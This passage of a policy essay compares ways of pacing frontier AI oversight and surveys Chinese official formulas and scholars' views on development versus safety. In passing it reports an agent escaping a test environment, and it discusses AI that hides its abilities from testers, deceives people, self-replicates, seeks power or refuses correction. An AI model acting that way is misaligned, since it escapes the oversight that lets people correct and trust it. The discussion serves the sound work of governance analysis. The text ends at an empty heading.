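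The comparison with banks is apt, but embedded evaluators have less power than bank examiners. American bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Even examiners can find a problem without getting it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's review found that the supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank act. Embedded evaluators largely answer the complaint that developers control the evidence, but they have no power to make a developer act on what they find.

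### Whether anything ever stops

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks companies use the language of pacing to avoid stopping. He compares them to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop and not just slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would pass before the decisive one, so the waits would total 84 days. Amodei's proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, which is much more useful, although a company could keep working with its older models in the meantime.

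Developers have voluntarily stopped work in 2026. Besides Anthropic's delay, OpenAI halted work on its strongest models in September after an agent got out of a test environment, Constantin reports. Both companies could choose when to resume, and under California's and New York's frontier laws and the White House accord, nobody outside a company can order it to stop. Häggström's complaint therefore fairly describes American practice, but not concurrent oversight in general, which can include the power to order a stop. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when developers may build AI above a given level of capability, which could mean a long wait.

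The precondition view differs from concurrent oversight in where it places the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence puts the probability that Northlight's next step causes a catastrophe between *a* and *b*, and the highest probability society will accept is *t*. Under concurrent oversight, the work stops if *a* > *t*, meaning even the lowest estimate of the risk is too high. Under the precondition view, the work may proceed only if *b* < *t*, meaning even the highest estimate is acceptable.

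If *t* is 1% and the evidence points to between 2% and 5%, Northlight must stop under both views. If the evidence points to between 0.1% and 5%, Northlight can continue with added safeguards under concurrent oversight but must stop under the precondition view. Better tests bring *a* and *b* closer together, so the two views agree more often as the science improves. At present *a* and *b* are far apart for the most capable models, so the choice between the two views matters a great deal.

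The recent company proposals combine the two approaches. Altman and Brockman would make developers show that their safeguards are adequate before passing a capability limit. This is the precondition view, though with no one to enforce it. Amodei's fifth principle comes close to it. Between the limits, both plans would let work continue under supervision. The *Science* article had a similar structure, with ordinary requirements for most frontier models and licensing for the exceptional ones. This seems the most defensible way to combine the approaches, because developers must prove safety only where a mistake could be irreversible. It fails if governments set the limits so high that a model causes a catastrophe before reaching one.

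A ban on superintelligence is stricter still. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Northlight couldn't meet those conditions by itself, however good its safety case. Safety tests can't establish public support, because people might refuse a superintelligence that worked exactly as its developers intended. Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

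## How Chinese officials describe the balance between development and security

In *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*, a speech to a conference in Shanghai on July 17, Xi (2026) said that China gives development and security equal weight. He wants AI to run "both fast and steadily", like a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that can cover about 500 kilometers in a day. Taken at face value, this promises that oversight will keep pace with development. But Chinese officials use several stock phrases for this balance, and some commit them to much less than others.

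### From the 2017 plan to the fine horse

In April 2016, before China had a national plan for AI, Xi told a meeting on internet policy that security is the precondition for development, that development guarantees security, and that the two should advance in step (同步推进). Advancing in step is a stronger commitment than giving the two equal weight, because it concerns timing. But he was talking about computer networks, and he did not repeat the phrase in his July 2026 speech on AI.

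The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. It was mainly a plan for growth, with a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030. It also told officials to take the risks seriously "while vigorously developing" AI, and to keep the technology safe, reliable and controllable. Regulation was planned in stages over the same period. Some fields were to have ethical norms and regulations by 2020. By 2025, China was to have an initial system of AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI's safety, with a more complete system by 2030.

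Xi used the words "safe, reliable and controllable" in October 2018, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's roughly two dozen top leaders. He told officials to anticipate AI's risks and guard against them. The People's Daily was still quoting that instruction in June 2026, in an article that called AI a key variable in national security.

The expert committee behind the 2019 governance principles called its approach to timing "agile governance" (敏捷治理) and wanted AI to become auditable and traceable "gradually". The foreign ministry's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative kept those aims but dropped the word "gradually". The Initiative calls for "ethics first" (伦理先行), the label Shen Peng and his co-authors gave to the European model, but calls for states to build up their laws step by step. A developer could follow that sequence and still spend years under principles that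 nobody can enforce.

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) writes that by August 2024 safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress. The Politburo held its next AI session in April 2025. At these sessions an outside expert lectures the leadership, and the topics can signal which issues the leaders consider important, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. The April session fits Sheehan's description. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that Xi asked for national mobilization of resources, self-reliance and a focus on applications, and wanted AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". He also told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, standards for use and ethical guidelines,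 and to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

In October 2025 the party's Central Committee made "coordinating development and security" one of the principles for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Its recommendations for the plan called on China to seize the high ground in industrial uses of AI, and then to strengthen AI governance, with the same list of laws, policies, standards and guidelines. When Xi used the list again in July 2026, less than 15 months after it had been part of an instruction to hurry, he said China was already making steady progress on it.

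The specific pledges in the July speech are almost all about development. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, centers for applying AI in partnership with groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also called for AI to stay under human control and for better measures against loss of control, but set no budget, test or deadline for either. A speech to foreign guests is a natural occasion to offer aid, so this emphasis on development is only weak evidence of his priorities at home.

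### What each formula commits officials to

The principle of giving development and security "equal weight" (发展和安全并重) rules out treating AI only as a danger or only as an opportunity. It has moved from speeches into Chinese law. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor in Beijing, described this history in Guangming Daily in September 2026. Government rules on deepfakes and generative AI adopted the principle first. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, then put support for AI research and computing power in the same paragraph as risk monitoring and safety supervision. On September 7, the Supreme People's Court told judges to apply the principle in disputes over AI.

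Zou's examples also show that a government could give security equal weight and still regulate after deployment. He counts tougher penalties as a way of giving security equal weight, including fines of up to 10 million yuan for network operators whose neglect of their security duties has especially serious consequences. Under the court's guidance, a company whose chatbot defames someone is liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim complains. Both measures address harm that has already happened.

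Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, explains the duty to "coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全) in an April essay for the party journal Qiushi, published in English by the newsletter Sinocism (Chen, 2026). He wants officials to plan the two together and carry them out together. But he calls development the "primary task" and national security the "number one priority", which doesn't tell officials which to favor when the two conflict. They can cite him to justify either delaying a model or hurrying it to market.

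"Inclusive and prudent" regulation (包容审慎) is the official phrase closest to "development first, governance later." Premier Li Keqiang included it in his 2017 work report as a principle for new industries. That June he told a cabinet meeting that many people had opposed the messaging app WeChat when it first appeared, but the government had decided to watch it for a while before making rules. Under the old approach, he said, there might have been no WeChat. He later said officials should observe a new kind of business for a time if they could not yet judge it, but act at once against fraud and threats to life.

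Li was defending a wait-and-see policy for apps, and later rules limit the principle. A State Council regulation on the business environment, in force since January 2020, requires officials to give new technologies enough room to develop while ensuring quality and safety. They may not ban such technologies out of hand or leave them unregulated. China's 2023 rules on generative AI combine the principle with supervision based on level of risk. In the People's Daily of December 1, 2026, Zhang Hongshi, party secretary of a provincial academy of social sciences, interpreted the principle more strictly. He wants lighter measures for most uses, but for high-risk uses he wants safety assessments, testing, continuous monitoring and legal entry requirements, which would leave little of the observation period Li defended.

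A "bottom line" (底线) is a minimum nobody may go below. Officials often use the term alongside the principle of giving development and security equal weight, though the two ideas can lead to different decisions. Suppose officials score two plans for releasing AI agents out of ten. Plan A gets 9 for development and 5 for security, and Plan B gets 7 and 8. If both goals count equally, Plan B wins 15 to 14. But if security is a bottom line set at 5, both plans pass, and an official who wants as much development as possible will choose Plan A. If officials raise the bottom line to 6, only Plan B passes.

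Chen uses the bottom-line version when he sets out the party's policy for developing AI. He calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement" (translated by Cowhig, 2026, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Depending on where the baseline is set, this could be stricter than giving security equal weight, or it could barely constrain development. The formula therefore means little until someone specifies the baseline for a particular danger.

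### Whether failing to develop is the greatest insecurity

A blunter slogan, "failing to develop is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全), implies that development should usually take priority when it conflicts with security. It does not appear in Xi's July speech or in the 2023 Initiative.

Xi came close to putting development first in May 2014, when he told a summit on Asian security that for most Asian countries development is the greatest security and the master key to the region's security problems. He was talking about regional conflict, so the remark should not be quoted as a statement about frontier models. Chen's April essay makes a milder claim, that security cannot last without development to support it, but the same passage adds that development cannot last without security to guarantee it.

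The slogan is right that falling behind in AI can be dangerous, because a country that cannot find the flaws in its own software depends on the restraint of countries that can find them. But this argument applies only to particular abilities, such as cyber defense. It is not a reason to release a faulty chatbot sooner, and it cannot prove that falling behind is worse than every risk of going ahead, including the risk of losing control of a system China built itself.

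### In step or behind

The most quoted official line on timing comes from a commentary in the People's Daily of September 7, 2026, in which Gu Yekai argued that wherever the horse of AI runs, regulation should follow. His verb, *gen* (跟), means to follow or keep up with, which places regulation at least slightly behind development.

The Chinese sentence is about place more than time. It pairs "runs to wherever" with "follows to wherever", so its plain meaning is that regulation should reach every field where people use AI. This fits the rest of the article, in which Gu reports that generative AI has more than 600 million users in China and that over 30% of the country's larger manufacturers use AI. He argues that AI has no consciousness, and that whether it creates value or risk depends on who uses it, how and for what. If so, it makes sense for regulators to follow AI into each field where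 people use it.

This claim fits poorly with the comparison of AI to a horse, which has a will of its own. Gu warns that without reins the horse may turn wild and escape human control, and he describes AI as moving from "passive training" toward "autonomous evolution". A regulator who worried about that would want controls in place before development begins.

Xi's words can be read both ways. He told the conference that the faster AI advances, the more promptly (及时) governments must improve their measures against loss of control. He also asked how governance can "keep up" (跟上) when technology challenges ethics. Xinhua's official English text translates this question as how to tackle ethical challenges "through adaptive governance", which omits the idea of governance trying to catch up.

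A Xinhua commentary on July 19 was more exact, saying that each time technology takes a step forward, governance must follow with a step. By that standard, governance may be at most one step behind. In a December article, Zhang Hongshi goes further, calling for safety capabilities to develop in sync (同步) with AI and for checks to start earlier, with requirements that run from research and testing through deployment to retirement. This is concurrent oversight as defined earlier, but Zhang is a provincial academic and his article doesn't bind any regulator.

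Together, these texts describe regulation that follows closely behind the technology. That may be enough for most consumer products, since a company can correct a faulty service within weeks, but a regulator one step behind may be too late to prevent irreversible harm. Gu counts the interval between versions of large language models in weeks, so a regulator could meet Xinhua's standard only with powers it already had.

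### Chen Yixin's six risks

Six days after Gu's commentary, Chen published an essay on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Its opening, which Caixin reproduced, takes from Xi the aim of keeping the initiative in both the development and the governance of AI. Chen's ministry runs China's foreign intelligence and its secret police. The finance site Jinrongjie carried his list of risks in his own order:

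1. Political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread political rumors cheaply and stir up conflict.
2. Cyberattacks. AI finds software flaws and builds malicious programs faster, so attackers need less skill and money.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies use AI to collect Chinese data, and Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
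4. Technological monopoly. Some countries use export controls, technical standards and closed systems to hold others back.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms can amplify prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and the law lags.
6. Warfare. The side whose algorithms sense, judge and strike more precisely gains the initiative. Chen cites the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

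Chen probably chose the order of the risks deliberately, though he does not say that he ranked them by importance. Under Xi's "holistic" doctrine of national security, political security is the foundation of all other kinds of security. It covers the rule of the Communist Party and the survival of its ideology. By Chen's figures, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, and a minister with his job would see each of them as a possible target for propaganda.

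Five of the six risks concern foreign powers or other hostile forces. Only the fifth is mainly about harm AI does in ordinary life, and none of the headings is about an AI system escaping human control. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in hacking. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

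Under the fifth risk, Chen, the serving security minister, makes an unusually frank admission of the pacing problem. Chen writes that AI has broken through the traditional framework for governing technology, so existing laws, ethical principles and mechanisms often lag behind in practice. The 2017 plan had promised an initial system of AI laws by 2025, and China did write many rules in those years, so legislative neglect doesn't explain the lag. Chen gives an example under another heading. An open-source agent tool nicknamed "Lobster" became a craze in the first half of 2026, although outsiders could use it to take remote control of users' devices and sensitive data leaked. Chen's warning came months after people had adopted the tool in large numbers.

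According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen calls for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, and more research on where AI is heading. He also wants faster work on specific laws covering research, development, application and oversight. This last proposal matters most for the timing of regulation, because a law that covers research and development could apply to a model before anyone sells it. Chen doesn't say what such a law should forbid.

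Chen also recommends more research on chips and basic software. He treats this as a security measure because dependence on foreign technology is his fourth risk, though an American reader might call it industrial policy. His reasoning is a narrower version of the slogan about failing to develop. If weakness in chips is a security problem, a subsidy for chips serves both development and security. The two then conflict much less often than the word "balance" suggests, and when they do, the people who want more development can also claim to be defending security.

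Chen's broad use of the word "security" is in some tension with Xi's July speech, which urged countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI. Xi added that no country should place its own security above that of others, so he was probably objecting to American export controls rather than the methods of Chen's ministry. Still, a foreign government could fairly ask why rumors are a national security matter if advanced chips are not.

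### One word for safety and security

In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and "security" protection from enemies. Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both, so the state's translators have to choose one each time. Xinhua used "safe" in its English report of the April 2025 session, but the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) puts "equal emphasis on development and security". The word also covers the political security at the top of Chen's list. A chatbot that praises a banned protest and a model that deceives its testers are therefore both *anquan* problems, though they have almost nothing else in common.

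Both senses appear in the decision of the party Central Committee's Third Plenum in July 2024. A passage on managing online opinion calls for better mechanisms to develop and manage generative AI, and a separate passage on public safety calls for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. An expert interviewed by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language, said this was the first time such a high-level document had referred directly to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than content control. The same expert thought that China's leaders no longer saw AI governance as mainly a matter of public opinion that they could leave to the internet regulator, and now saw it as a matter of national power.

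*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", has a similar double meaning. When Xi says that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, he appears to mean that people must be able to control it. At the April 2025 session he also called for chips and software that are "independent and controllable" (自主可控), meaning China must be able to control them. A domestic model that nobody could switch off would meet the second requirement but not the first.

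Outside critics see a political purpose behind this vocabulary. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (September 2026) that the real tension in China is between control and speed, as the state wants AI to spread quickly but also wants to control its effects on society. The introduction to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, is headed "From AI safety to political control". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns more generally that China's understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from Western ones.

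Chen's essay is good evidence for this reading. So is Beijing's refusal to slow AI development even as it warned about the technology, which Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* the day after the essay appeared. If the real balance is between control and speed, China should be willing to delay products that threaten the party's hold on information, but much less willing to delay those whose dangers are purely technical.

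But this reading is incomplete, because Chinese officials have often talked about loss of control. The 2023 Initiative called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi repeated the demand in July 2026, and a Xinhua commentary two days later discussed preventing AI from running out of control and turning against human welfare. Zhang Hongshi lists loss of control as a separate risk from made-up answers, deepfakes and the misuse of data, and the official AI Safety Governance Framework also covers it. These statements are easy to make, and "human control" can be a euphemism for the party's control, but a government that cared only about censorship would have no need to warn about machines that act on their own.

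Political control and safety control of AI also share some tools. A state that can order a company to withdraw a chatbot for political reasons can use the same power against a model that is good at designing viruses. No American federal agency has a comparable routine power over releases. But the two kinds of control need different tests, because asking a model about forbidden topics does not show whether it hides its abilities. An inspector trained in political testing might approve a very dangerous model because its answers are politically acceptable.

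The best test of Lee's reading would be a model that is politically harmless but technically dangerous. If regulators held it back, they would be slowing development to protect people from the model itself. Xi's promise of timely measures against loss of control suggests that regulators should hold such a model back, but he has not said which capabilities would require a developer to stop.

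## What Chinese scholars and scientists dispute

Chinese leaders promise that safety will keep up with development, but Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, complained in 2026 that China's AI companies build a model first and add safety guardrails later. His criticism appeared in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's magazine, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026).

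That is "development first, governance later" within one company's engineering schedule. A company can build safety into a model without any law requiring it, and a law might require only a filter on the finished product. So Chinese experts who share Zhou's complaint can still disagree about whether the state should act early, who should write the rules, and whether anyone should slow down.

Zhou and three colleagues had given their reasons in a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu et al., 2024). The paper criticizes a "reactive approach" in which developers add protection only after someone finds a weakness. Simulated attacks find particular flaws and miss others, people can tamper with the watermarks that identify AI-made content, and guardrails added at the end often make a model less useful. The paper calls the resulting powerful but fragile systems "crippled AI".

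Zhou's alternative is to build safety into AI from the start instead of adding it later. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a skeptical but friendly review, examined his laboratory's main attempt, the model SafeWork-R1. Its developers first trained it on examples of step-by-step reasoning, then rewarded answers that a program could check. Other leading developers do much the same, so it is hard to distinguish building safety in from adding it later. Still, the review credits the laboratory with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

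### The 45-degree line

Despite its name, the AI-45° Law is a recommendation that AI safety and capability improve at the same rate, which would trace a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. Yang and his co-authors say that real progress has fallen far below that line. Zhou allows short-term swings but does not want AI to stay below or above the line for long, because either would hold back development and industrial use (Xinhua Silk Road). Under this scheme, unlike the precondition view, too much safety is therefore also a fault.

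The red lines mark catastrophic dangers in the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. Yang and colleagues take five of them from a 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing: AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, helps develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks, or deceives people. The yellow line is an early warning before the red lines. Models need only basic tests until they cross it, and much more rigorous checks after that. This is concurrent oversight, with something close to a prohibition at the red lines. But Yang and colleagues don't say who would draw the yellow line or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

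It also gives no common unit for the two axes, so the angle depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose a developer's capability score rises by 50 points in a year and its safety score, marked out of 100, rises by 15. The line then rises at about 17 degrees, which counts as dangerously unbalanced. If the same safety test were marked out of 1,000, the safety gain would be 150 points and the angle about 72 degrees, and the same model would count as overcautious.

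Measuring both axes by harm would help. Let *H* be the damage from one successful misuse of a model and *f* the fraction of attempts that get past its safeguards. The expected harm per attempt is *H* × *f*. Now plot log *H* as capability and log(1/*f*) as safety. Since

log *H* − log(1/*f*) = log(*H* × *f*)

every 45-degree line on this graph joins points with the same expected harm. If a new model raises the damage from $1 million to $10 million, its safeguards must cut successful attempts from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 to keep the expected harm at $1,000 per attempt.

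This gives the law a sensible meaning, but the angle doesn't determine how high the line should be. A developer can stay on a 45-degree line that is too low, since 100,000 attempts at $1,000 of damage each would do $100 million of damage. Testing also gets harder as a developer moves up the line. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds, evaluators would need about 30,000 separate attacks without a single failure of the safeguards. The formula also covers only misuse by people, and nobody knows what to count as an "attempt" when the worry is that the model itself escapes control.

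Safety may not be a single quantity, so a single score could show progress even when one kind of safety has not improved. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that tests frontier models, reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated (*AI Safety in China*, 2026).

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, thinks intelligence and control are in tension, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. If he is right, some gains in capability reduce safety, and a developer can't improve both just by spending more on each. Zhang still wants supervision throughout research, development and use. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

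The 45-degree line illustrates Zhou's complaint, but a regulator couldn't enforce the line without first choosing particular dangers, tests and limits. Those choices alone would determine what the regulator enforced.

### Safety first for superintelligence

Zeng Yi once wanted safety to keep pace with technology, but for superintelligence he wants safety to come first. In an interview with a People's Daily commentator, which China Daily excerpted in February, he said developers can deal with leaked personal data and disinformation as they go, by repeatedly attacking a model, improving its defenses and testing it again. He said they can't do the same with superintelligence, because even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could be catastrophic.

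Developers now teach models human values mainly by having people rate the models' answers. Zeng also expects this method to fail with a superintelligence, because he thinks people would find much of its thinking incomprehensible and could hardly rate its answers. He therefore opposes weakening safeguards to protect a model's performance, and would rather "slow down a bit" than risk something irreversible.

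Zeng's remedy is the weakest part of his argument. He hopes AI will develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, but he offers no way to tell real altruism from a good imitation. An AI that acts on its own morality might also refuse correction. But this weakness supports his view on timing, because if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, that is a good reason not to build one yet. His case for waiting doesn't depend on his further claim that such a system would be conscious, since an unconscious one could pursue the wrong goal just as effectively.

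Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the same 2023 pause letter as Zeng, but when later asked whether capability and safety conflict, he said that people shouldn't blunt a spear because it is sharp, and should build stronger shields. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development. Logogram points out that his own academy has not produced much safety research.

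Others doubt that the danger is near. Lu Chuanying (2026), a vice dean at Tongji University, says in *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition* that most forecasts for human-level AI are too optimistic. He worries more about huge spending on chips that brings no breakthrough. If he is right, slowing work on superintelligence is less urgent. As long as the limits didn't spread to ordinary models, slowing it would also sacrifice less, because nobody could build superintelligence soon anyway.

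Scientists who worry about nearer dangers also have reasons to act early. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio and others in London in April 2026. The meeting's statement warned that groups with little technical skill could gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, and called on countries to work together to prevent this (Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026)). Lu's doubts about human-level AI don't apply to this warning.

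### Soft landings

Liu Yuanchun, an economist and president of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, wants AI governance to start much earlier. At a forum on September 24, he rejected the idea that "spontaneous order" can by itself bring society to a soft landing, according to Yicai's *为什么说AI治理的关口必须前移* (2026).

The first of his two main reasons is that AI might escape human control. He relies on warnings from technology executives, and says that if they are right, society needs comprehensive regulation and a safety net. But executives may have their own reasons for describing their products as immensely powerful.

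His second reason is closer to his field, economics. He argues that even if AI destroys nothing, it will change who has work and who has money. He cites a July open letter in which nearly 200 researchers and business people, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for governments to prepare. The argument depends only on AI spreading faster than workers can retrain, not on superintelligence. But preparing for this means changing welfare, taxes and education, which a country could do without testing any frontier models. Liu's forward gate covers much more than Zhou's and is much less specific.

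Jiang Xiaojuan, an economist and former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, comes closest to defending the spontaneous order that Liu rejects. She would leave most governance to networks of companies and communities, and her argument starts with the record of central regulation. By mid-2022, organizations around the world had published more than 200 sets of AI principles, most of them repeating the same ideals, and few had led to any action. She also cites the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when ChatGPT left it out of date.

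Jiang adds a political reason. People once accepted general rules partly because they couldn't tell how the rules would affect them. Now every company and profession can work out what it stands to lose, so governments find it much harder to win consent for a broad law by appealing to the common good.

Jiang's best example is Yuanbao, an AI assistant made by the Chinese technology company Tencent. In early 2025, its new user agreement gave Tencent a permanent, irrevocable license to use whatever people uploaded or generated. Users protested, and between March 1 and 5 Tencent revised the agreement three times, apologized, and confirmed that users kept their rights. Tencent responded faster than any regulator could have. The government said nothing throughout and, Jiang suggests, may not have known about the dispute.

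The example works because users could read the agreement, understand what they were losing and switch to a rival in seconds. If somebody else's AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company may not know, and it has no subscription to cancel. Concern for its reputation therefore restrains a developer only from harms that its customers can see and care about.

Jiang writes that only developers really know how their algorithms work, and that the public may not discover a safety problem for a long time. She therefore wants the state to make transparency compulsory and to give public authorities or selected researchers access to data. Her network of communities depends on the state making this rule early.

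For malicious use, though, she thinks severe punishment matters more than strict prevention. A knife can cut vegetables or wound somebody, and banning knives would sacrifice too much legitimate use. She makes an exception for high-risk fields such as finance and the military, where she wants stricter controls beforehand. Otherwise, her position is close to the regulate-after-deployment view and has the same weakness against irreversible harm. Punishment also does little about attackers abroad.

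Jiang and Liu disagree less than their language implies. Like Liu, Jiang doubts that AI will create enough jobs to replace the ones it takes, and she wants faster work on new systems of redistribution and social security. They mainly disagree about who should govern the ordinary uses of AI. Jiang has the better argument there, though Liu's is stronger for harms to people who never chose to use the product.

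Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, offers a business reason for putting safety first. He told a conference in January that countries will win or lose in AI depending on how widely they use it, and that lack of trust is an obstacle to wider use. The public must dare to use AI, power companies and banks to adopt it, and regulators to manage it (环球时报, *生成式AI加速演进，新挑战怎么防*, 2026). This argument appeals to officials who care mostly about growth, but buyers reward only the kinds of safety they can judge, and a bank choosing an assistant has little reason to ask whether the model could also help design a virus.

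### Governing in quick, small steps

Xue Lan tries to keep the speed Jiang wants without giving up the state's role. He chaired the expert committee that wrote the 2019 governance principles, and he is the best-known Chinese advocate of "agile governance", in which regulators talk to companies early, start with flexible measures and revise them often based on the results. He favors this approach because of the pacing problem, which he describes as a "time lag" between technology and rules (Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*).

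In the same discussion, Song Guoyou of Fudan University came close to arguing that AI is too young to govern. He said AI is still at an early stage and has not taken shape, so countries would struggle to put particular priorities and rules into practice now. But he was talking about global rules, which need agreement between rivals, whereas a national regulator can test a rule on its own and change it the next year.

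Xue has since put more weight on preparation. In a People's Daily interview in July 2026, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he sorted AI's risks into misuse, loss of control, and effects on society as a whole. He said the first two have begun to appear and that loss of control worries him most. Earlier technologies gave people decades to adapt, he said, but a new one can now arrive "like a tsunami", so past experience is a poor guide and preparation is essential.

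He also praised China for introducing laws quickly when a problem emerges. That speed is a virtue, but it still means governing after the problem appears. Agile governance suits mistakes that people can notice and correct. It offers much less protection against the danger Xue described next, in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers. He said this stage "must be avoided". Regulators can't learn how to avoid it by letting it happen once, so they would need a limit set in advance. In the interview, Xue didn't say who should set that limit or how anyone would detect a company approaching it.

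### The nuclear comparison

People who want fixed limits on AI often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. In 2023, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, suggested an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, call the nuclear analogy a trap in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025).

They give three differences between nuclear technology and AI. First, nuclear technology came from secret laboratories and needs rare materials that inspectors can track, while AI advances through open research and becomes valuable by spreading into every industry. Second, nuclear regulators know what the danger is, though not always where it is, while AI regulators and companies share the "common ignorance" that Xue has also described, since neither can predict what the danger will be. Third, one strict central system suits a few dangerous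 materials, but AI already has a patchwork of standards, audits and national rules that no single agency could replace.

Su and Jia also think the comparison does damage by encouraging governments to treat AI as a weapon, which leads to secrecy and less open research. It may even speed up the race, because countries remember how the nuclear treaty treated latecomers and could rush to develop AI before similar restrictions arrive. Anyone who announces a future limit faces this problem, with companies as well as countries, which is a reason to enforce rules soon after announcing them.

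Their account fits AI in use better than AI in training. Downloaded models spread like any other software, but training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and Xue thinks perhaps only China and the United States can currently do it. Su and Jia themselves note that computing power became a bottleneck when large language models arrived. A few huge data centers are much easier to find than millions of users, so nuclear-style inspections might work before a developer publishes a model's weights but would be nearly useless afterwards.

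The criticism also does not apply to some nuclear comparisons. Weng's warning of an AI "Chernobyl" is about an accident in a badly designed system, and engineers can learn from reactor accidents without believing that AI spreads like uranium.

Su and Jia conclude that people should learn to live with uncertainty and avoid policies driven by fear. They prefer to compare AI with electricity, the internet or food safety. Their advice on fear is good, but uncertainty about a danger doesn't show that it is small. Food safety is also an odd comparison to use in favor of light rules, because food companies face hygiene requirements and inspections before anyone falls ill.

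### How much the experts matter

Zhou chairs a national standards group whose vice-chairs come from four state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At its first meeting on March 31, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026)). The role gives him influence beyond his public statements, because people who write technical standards can decide what a vague legal duty means in practice.

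On June 29, within weeks of Zhou's article, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that called for better testing and certification systems. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concluded that Beijing was preparing to control the release of models. The party had already called for a system to supervise AI safety in July 2024, so Zhou's article may have prepared readers for a decision that officials had largely made, rather than prompted it.

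One article is weak evidence of what the regulator plans. Suppose an observer thought there was a 50% chance that the regulator was planning a testing regime, and that its magazine would run an article like Zhou's 80% of the time if it was and 40% of the time if it wasn't. After seeing the article, the observer should raise the estimate to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%. If the magazine was equally likely to run the article with or without a plan, the estimate should stay at 50%.

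Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the party's guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, according to Logogram, but they have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't settled on a view. Logogram doubts that their warnings are a show for foreigners, because most appeared in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, with no publicity abroad. That is a good reason to believe the concern is real, though it doesn't show that anyone in power acts on it.

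Direct access to the leadership may not change much either. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who worried early about catastrophic risks, had lectured the Politburo on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that it was at first unclear whether concerns like his were reaching government deliberations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judged that much of the academic debate had little effect on policy, and that the internet regulator was in no hurry to add binding rules after issuing its rules on generative AI.

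Zeng's interview is a reason to be cautious about inferring policy from the press. A commentator from the party's main newspaper conducted it, and a state newspaper printed excerpts in English under a headline in favor of going slowly. But seven months later, Beijing rejected American calls to slow AI development.

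## What Chinese rules require before and after release

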